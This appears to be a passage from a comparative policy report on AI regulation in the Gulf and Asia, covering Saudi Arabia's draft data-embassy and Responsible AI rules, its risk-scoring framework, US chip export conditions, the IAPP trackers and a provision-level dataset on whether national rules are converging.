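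Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published the draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025. Despite its name, the draft has no rules on building or using AI. It would create "data embassies", which are data centres, or separate parts of them, where a foreign state's law governs the data. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes three kinds of data embassy.

| | Who runs it | What it holds | Whose law applies |
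|---|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government | That government's own data and services | The foreign government's |
| Extended hub | An outside operator | The operator's data and services | The guest country's, meaning the foreign state linked to the hub |
| Virtual hub | An approved company incorporated in Saudi Arabia | Its customers' data and services | That of the foreign state where the customers are based |

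A private hub needs a treaty-like agreement between the two governments, and its staff would have immunities similar to those of diplomats. The virtual hub is more unusual because it extends foreign law to ordinary commercial customers. If a Saudi company ran virtual hubs in Riyadh for a French insurer and a Korean hospital, French law, including the EU's GDPR, would govern the insurer's files and Korean law would govern the hospital's, perhaps in the same building. A French court could issue a binding order about the insurer's data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce it.

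This differs from the Brussels effect. A state that copies EU law applies one foreign model to everyone in its territory and must amend its own statute to keep up with the original. The Saudi draft would leave domestic law unchanged and admit every foreign legal system that the hubs' customers bring with them. If France changed its law, the rules for French data in Riyadh would change too, without a decision by the Saudi government. The insurer would find less difference between Paris and Riyadh, but the law inside Saudi Arabia would become less uniform.

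Foreign law would still operate only with Saudi permission. The Council of Ministers could end an agreement or withdraw an approval to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations ended. Saudi authorities could also intervene in a virtual hub they thought threatened national interests. The kingdom is much stricter about its own data. Its data protection law requires companies to store personal data domestically and allows transfers abroad only under specific conditions, according to Crowell & Moring.

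Saudi Arabia's hub law is still a draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The draft is mainly about who has authority over stored information, so even if it passes, a foreign state's AI rules might not apply alongside its data rules.

### Saudi Arabia's own AI rules

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which the government set up in 2019, is the main body for AI used in the kingdom. In April 2026 it consulted on a draft Responsible AI Policy. The draft covers government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in Saudi Arabia.

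Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026) describes four proposed tiers of risk. Nobody could release a critical-risk system. Developers could release a high-risk system only after SDAIA had accredited its safety reports and test results, whereas Vietnam lets providers assess some high-risk systems themselves. SDAIA could also suspend critical or high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against providers that broke the rules. Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and for organisations in high-risk sectors.

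Digital Policy Alert adds that the draft would require developers to watermark all AI outputs. This is broader than Vietnam's marking rule. Access Partnership, a consultancy, says the draft also includes registration for some applications, audits for high-risk systems and ethics labels that show how far a company has complied.

It is unclear whether the policy is final. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) labels several other documents "draft" but not this one, which is only weak evidence that it has been adopted. The policy's legal force is also uncertain. CMS explains that SDAIA's instruments are binding only if they are linked to an enforceable law, such as the data protection law. A policy with compulsory accreditation and suspension orders would need such a link, or companies could dispute SDAIA's power to punish them.

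#### The risk management framework

SDAIA's other main document of 2026 is a national framework for managing AI risk. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates it to April, but Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* (2026) dates it to 14 July, the day Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported the launch. The framework is meant for government and private organisations in every sector, and DGA Group describes it as non-binding.

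An organisation first describes its system and lists what could go wrong. It then rates each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, and multiplies the two:

risk level = likelihood × impact.

Scores of 1 or 2 are low, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 16 catastrophic. Suppose a hospital estimates that its triage tool has a 20 per cent chance each year of misdirecting patients, and rates the harm as high. Likelihood and harm are both rated 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, a high risk. If checks by nurses cut the chance to 5 per cent, the likelihood rating falls to 2 and the score to 6, a medium risk. The organisation then decides whether to approve, limit or stop the system, and keeps monitoring it.

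Oddly, the Saudi framework gives a risk with a catastrophic impact but less than a 1 per cent annual chance a score of 4, which is medium. Eight risks in the framework's own worked example, a tool that helps officials draft memos and reports, fall in the same band. The EU and Vietnamese laws avoid this problem by assigning many systems to a tier according to their use, and "high risk" in those laws is a legal category that triggers duties. In the Saudi framework, it is a score that an organisation calculates for itself.

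DGA Group expects binding rules to eventually follow these non-binding documents. The draft policy's content makes that plausible, but according to CMS, Saudi Arabia has not announced a process for passing an AI law.

### A shared Gulf model, or competition for investment?

The case for convergence rests on three things that many Gulf states have in common. They have ethics principles, and all six can draw on a regional manual. At least four have data protection laws, and Crowell & Moring finds that those of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE largely follow the GDPR. Saudi Arabia and now the UAE each have a central authority for AI and data, and Bahrain's bill would create an AI unit.

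The authorities have similar names but different roles. SDAIA enforces the Saudi data protection law and, under the draft policy, would decide which high-risk systems could be released. The UAE authority's announced compliance work is with federal bodies. Bahrain's unit would license developers, but the government doubts that the country needs the unit. The Gulf states have converged on subject matter and the wording of principles, but much less on legal force.

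The UAE and Saudi Arabia appear to be competing for AI investment. The UAE's strategy aims for about $91 billion in additional growth, and Saudi Arabia announced plans in 2024 for a $40 billion AI investment fund. The UAE's financial zones offer foreign companies common-law courts and regulators, while the proposed Saudi hubs would offer them home-country law. But competition doesn't always make rules differ. Qatar has its own financial centre with a separate legal system, much as Dubai does, which suggests that states competing for the same investors may copy one another's methods.

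Countries that compete can still regulate AI strictly at home. Saudi Arabia proposed its strict Responsible AI Policy less than a year after the consultation on the hub law closed. The government can pursue both because the hub law is designed to attract foreign data, while the policy would govern AI used inside the kingdom. Competition explains the special legal zones better than the idea of a shared model does, but it does not explain the ethics manual or the Saudi plan to accredit high-risk systems.

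### American chips and their conditions

American export controls could align Gulf practice without new Gulf legislation. Companies need US permission to ship the most advanced AI chips to the region, so Washington can attach conditions. Crowell & Moring reports that in May 2025 the White House said it would allow the UAE access to hundreds of thousands of these chips for a campus that the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners. The White House also said the UAE had committed to align its national security regulations further with US regulations and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

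In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to the UAE's G42 and to Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The department thus placed similar conditions on the leading AI companies of two competing states, and it could refuse them more chips if they failed to comply.

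This is convergence in legal force, but on a narrow subject. The public statements cover security, reporting and chip diversion, and don't mention bias, human oversight or labels on AI content. The requirements apply to companies that obtain the chips, not to most businesses that use AI. If a virtual hub in Riyadh ran on such chips, the customer's home law would govern the data, the Saudi government could intervene on security grounds, and the US export licence would restrict the hardware.

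## What trackers, datasets and comparative studies show

To tell whether AI regulation across Asia and the Gulf is converging, researchers have to count something, and the answer depends on whether they count states, documents or individual duties. Comparing laws two at a time shows only how particular countries, such as Korea and Japan, differ.

### Counting states: the IAPP tracker

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, publishes a country-by-country table of AI laws and policies. Its *Global AI Legislation Tracker* covered 15 jurisdictions when last updated on 25 August 2023. The successor, the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, covered 24 in January 2024 and 29 by January 2026.

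The list has almost doubled, but that is not evidence that the amount of AI law has. The editors choose which places to cover, and they warn in every edition that they cover only a subset and that the tracker's map does not show how active governments are. They added Bangladesh and Indonesia in January 2024, but Bangladesh's strategy covered a period that had begun in 2019, and Indonesia had a strategy from 2020 and a non-binding circular on ethics. Absence from the list does not mean that a government is inactive on AI, since no edition covers Bahrain, which has an AI bill, or Qatar, whose central bank has AI rules.

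Seven Asian and Gulf states appear in all three editions, so comparing them shows change better than the length of the list does. The first column below is based on the August 2023 edition. The second is based on the laws and drafts already described and, for Singapore and India's guidelines, on the dataset by Schwab and colleagues.

| | August 2023 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI | Also binding rules on labelling |
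| India | No AI-specific law; a proposed Digital India Act | Governance guidelines; binding labelling rules for online platforms |
| Japan | Non-binding guidance | A statute without enforceable duties on companies |
| Saudi Arabia | A national strategy | Ethics principles, a risk framework and drafts |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools | Still mainly voluntary, with three binding instruments that touch on general-purpose AI |
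| South Korea | A bill | A binding horizontal law |
| UAE | A national strategy and guidance | More guidance; binding rules in a Dubai free zone |

The seven jurisdictions have converged in subject matter, since all now have some rules or guidance on how companies should use AI, but these measures differ more in legal force than they once did. According to the IAPP, China was the only one of the seven with binding rules on AI in August 2023. Three years later, Korea has a binding law for all sectors, India has binding rules on one topic, and Saudi Arabia is still working with guidance and drafts.

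The tracker is less reliable for dating these moves. China's rules on "deep synthesis" (media that AI has generated or altered) had applied since January 2023, but the August 2023 edition lists them as a draft. The January 2024 edition lists them as in force, so a reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that China adopted them that autumn. The Saudi entry changed even more, from "no laws and policies specific to AI" to a description of the national strategy. Yet both editions link to the same strategy document, which the editors had moved from the background column to the AI policy column. They also removed a similar sentence from India's entry, although India's proposed act was still a proposal.

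The label "in force" can also mislead. The January 2024 edition applies it both to China's binding measures on generative AI and to the country's 2017 development plan, a statement of industrial policy. Another column lists other relevant laws, including India's Motor Vehicles Act and Singapore's Road Traffic Act. Counting every item marked "in force" would greatly overstate the amount of AI law in countries that had hardly any.

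The IAPP editors see one common pattern, in which governments usually begin with a national strategy or an ethics policy and legislate later, if at all. All seven states had a strategy or development plan by 2024, but only some went on to legislate.

Other well-known counts also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues point out that Stanford's AI Index counts AI-related bills passed only in G20 states. It therefore leaves out two of the four new Asian laws, because Vietnam and Taiwan are not members. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator is much broader, with 89 state profiles, but such inventories often record that a document exists without recording which duties it imposes or on whom.

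### Counting duties: the Schwab dataset

Schwab and colleagues tried to fill that gap by reading the laws and guidelines provision by provision. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, including Korea, Japan, India, Singapore, Taiwan and the UAE. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it contained rules aimed at the particular risks of such models. They then looked for provisions on four matters:

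- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- testing models, or checking what companies claim about them
- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents.

The researchers collected 101 documents and 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 per cent) are binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85, and ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The researchers also recorded 205 "confirmed absences", where they completed a search on one of the four matters and found nothing. Recording these absences improves on a tracker, in which a blank may mean either that a state has no rule or that nobody looked.

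| | Provisions | Binding | Main route by which testing requirements reach companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | A statute that binds developers |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | Conditions for selling to the government |
| India | 20 | 1 | Published methods that companies may use |
| Singapore | 27 | Some, in three instruments | Published methods and testing kits |
| UAE | 32 | 2 | Financial supervision and free-zone certification |

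The UAE has twice as many provisions as Korea, but only two are binding, a quarter of Korea's number. Both are in the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre and set conditions on the commercial use of AI. In 2026 the centre added a certification scheme, in which outside bodies accredited by its data protection commissioner check whether systems comply. Schwab and colleagues call it the most explicit arrangement for third-party certification in their sample, though it covers only that financial district.

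Japan is the only Asian state in the sample with more than one provision on each of the four matters, but none of those provisions is binding. Japan's 2025 AI act is not in the binding total because the dataset counts only rules directed at general-purpose AI. Taiwan's AI Basic Act is excluded for the same reason, although two binding sectoral laws in Taiwan do count.

The convergence in "form" among these states rests on few provisions in some areas. Korea, Japan, India and Singapore each have at least one provision on all four matters, but India and Singapore have only one each on systemic risk. Korea has only one on incident reporting, which comes from voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Taiwan and the UAE have none on incident reporting.

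Even states that address the same danger often use different techniques. To address the risk that people lose control of an AI system, India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, while Emirati ethics documents say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. A company can check whether a human approved an action, but showing that a model will never deceive anyone would require a very different kind of test.

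The gap between what provisions say and what they legally require is clearest in testing. Of the dataset's 136 provisions on testing and checking, only six are binding. Two of those six, one in the EU and one in Korea, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. In 90 of the 136, the party being checked does the checking itself. Most provisions name a type of test without stating what result would count as a failure, so two states can both recommend "safety testing" and still disagree about whether the same model is safe.

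Schwab and colleagues conclude from this evidence that Asia-Pacific jurisdictions "are not converging on a shared regulatory model", and that Korea is as far from Japan and Singapore as any of the three is from the EU. The first claim follows from their data, but the second is doubtful. In their sample, only Korea and the EU attach duties to a measurable property of the model, and only they require developers to evaluate models. On those two points, Korea is clearly closer to the EU than to Japan.

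### What the dataset leaves out

The most important limit is that a single survey, which closed on 30 July 2026, can show how alike the rules are but not whether they are growing more alike. Schwab and colleagues propose repeating the survey after twelve months. Until someone does, the comparison with 2023 depends on flawed sources like the IAPP tracker.

The sample also omits China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. China is excluded because it hosts frontier developers. The other two are not among the 20, which the researchers chose partly by which languages they could read. One of the paper's main findings is that no provider outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents, but Vietnam's decree of May 2026 imposes one. The decree might have been out of scope even if Vietnam had been included, because it is not aimed at general-purpose models. Vietnam would probably look close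 to the EU in a dataset on high-risk uses such as credit and health, but might barely appear in one on general-purpose AI.

The researchers also left out AI promotion, deliberately excluding computing access, skills and industrial policy. The new laws of Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Taiwan are most alike on these subjects, so a count that included them would show more convergence among the four than a count of safety duties does.

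The numbers are a better measure of how much a state has written on a subject than of how strict its rules are. The researchers normally recorded each section of a law as one provision, so a duty split across three sections counts as three provisions. Each of Korea's eight binding provisions counts the same as an EU one, although Korea's fines are much lower. The four matters come partly from the EU AI Act, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, which helps the EU score well on completeness.

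The paper is a working draft, and some of its coding is open to question. A summary table lists Taiwan as having provisions on testing, but according to the text it has none. The researchers relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean and Arabic documents, which they checked by translating the text back and having experts settle differences. The main findings held when they removed the twelve documents that qualified only because they define generative AI, so the broad pattern seems more reliable than the individual entries.

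### When guidance works like law

Schwab and colleagues caution readers about Japan's score of zero. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds. It named no supplier, but everyone concerned knew which one the government meant.

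The government's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI works more openly. Ministries use check sheets to test whether a product meets the requirements, then verify it before release and again after a major model update. A company that ignores the guideline breaks no law but may lose the contract. If it never sells to the state, it can ignore the guideline without consequence, unless the expert's wider point about ministries is right.

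Besides the 85 binding provisions, the dataset has 55 recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers, 15 of them from financial authorities in the UAE, Korea, Britain and Israel. Counting all 55 as binding, on the grounds that regulators can enforce them, would raise the binding share from 22 per cent to at most 37 per cent. Some of Japan's procurement requirements, which the researchers classed separately, would add to that. Legal force would still be unevenly spread, but Japan and the UAE would look less permissive than their scores suggest.

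This is a reason to be cautious about the zero, but not yet to replace it with another number. The argument rests largely on expert testimony, and the researchers did not observe whether companies comply. Japan's AI act depends on the same kind of pressure, so evidence on how companies respond to ministry guidance would help settle how strict the country really is.

### Do the analysts disagree about facts or about words?

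Some analysts who appear to disagree use "convergence" to mean different things. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 essay by C. Hodes, *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided?*, which expects "convergence through practice", where voluntary commitments gradually develop into shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. This doesn't require legislation, so Hodes could accept every figure in the dataset and still expect convergence.

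Suppose a developer runs one set of safety tests on a model and uses the results in Singapore to show that it followed a voluntary toolkit, in Tokyo to help win a government contract, and in Seoul, if the model is powerful enough to fall under the Korean act, to help meet a legal duty. Someone who studies company practice would see convergence, because the developer does the same work everywhere, but a lawyer would see fragmentation, because only the Korean authorities can punish a developer for skipping the tests.

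A third group doesn't expect the rules to become uniform and asks only that they be compatible. Hiroki Habuka calls this "pluralistic interoperability" in the title of a 2025 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Singapore, for example, had agreed a "crosswalk" with the United States, as IAPP recorded in January 2024, that links its AI Verify testing toolkit to the American government's risk management framework. A company that has used one can see which parts of the other it has already covered. This can save the company work, but it can't supply a pass mark that neither framework contains or give a regulator powers it lacks. Schwab and colleagues similarly suggest in their conclusion that harmonisation efforts should work with the differences instead of waiting for the laws to match.

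Other disputes are about what will happen. Christoph predicts that practice will drive rules apart. Where governments leave their guidance unfinished, he argues, companies build compliance systems on their own reading of each law, and these become expensive to unify later. Hodes is also describing company behaviour, and the two can't both be right about the same market. Vietnam would be a good place to test them, because its law took effect before its supporting rules were ready. It would support Hodes if companies there adapt their EU files, and Christoph if they build a separate Vietnamese system and keep it.

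A Chatham House paper of March 2026, *Breaking the Deadlock on AI Governance*, is more pessimistic about agreement between governments. It argues that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, because private companies hold the data on what models can do, rival powers will not accept binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce them. Schwab and colleagues think states can do a lot alone before then, for example by giving their AI testing institutes the power to act on their findings. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because a state can strengthen its own institute without a treaty. But if each state does so separately, binding law will spread while tests and thresholds may still differ.

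The sources differ on the enforcement powers of the UAE's new federal authority for AI and data. Schwab and colleagues class it as one of only four specialised AI bodies in their sample with such powers, but no powers over private developers appear in the launch accounts described earlier. The researchers may have seen a founding text that goes further, or they may count powers over government departments as enforcement. The difference matters for the Gulf because a federal regulator with power over private companies would put the UAE much closer to the Korean model than its two binding provisions suggest.
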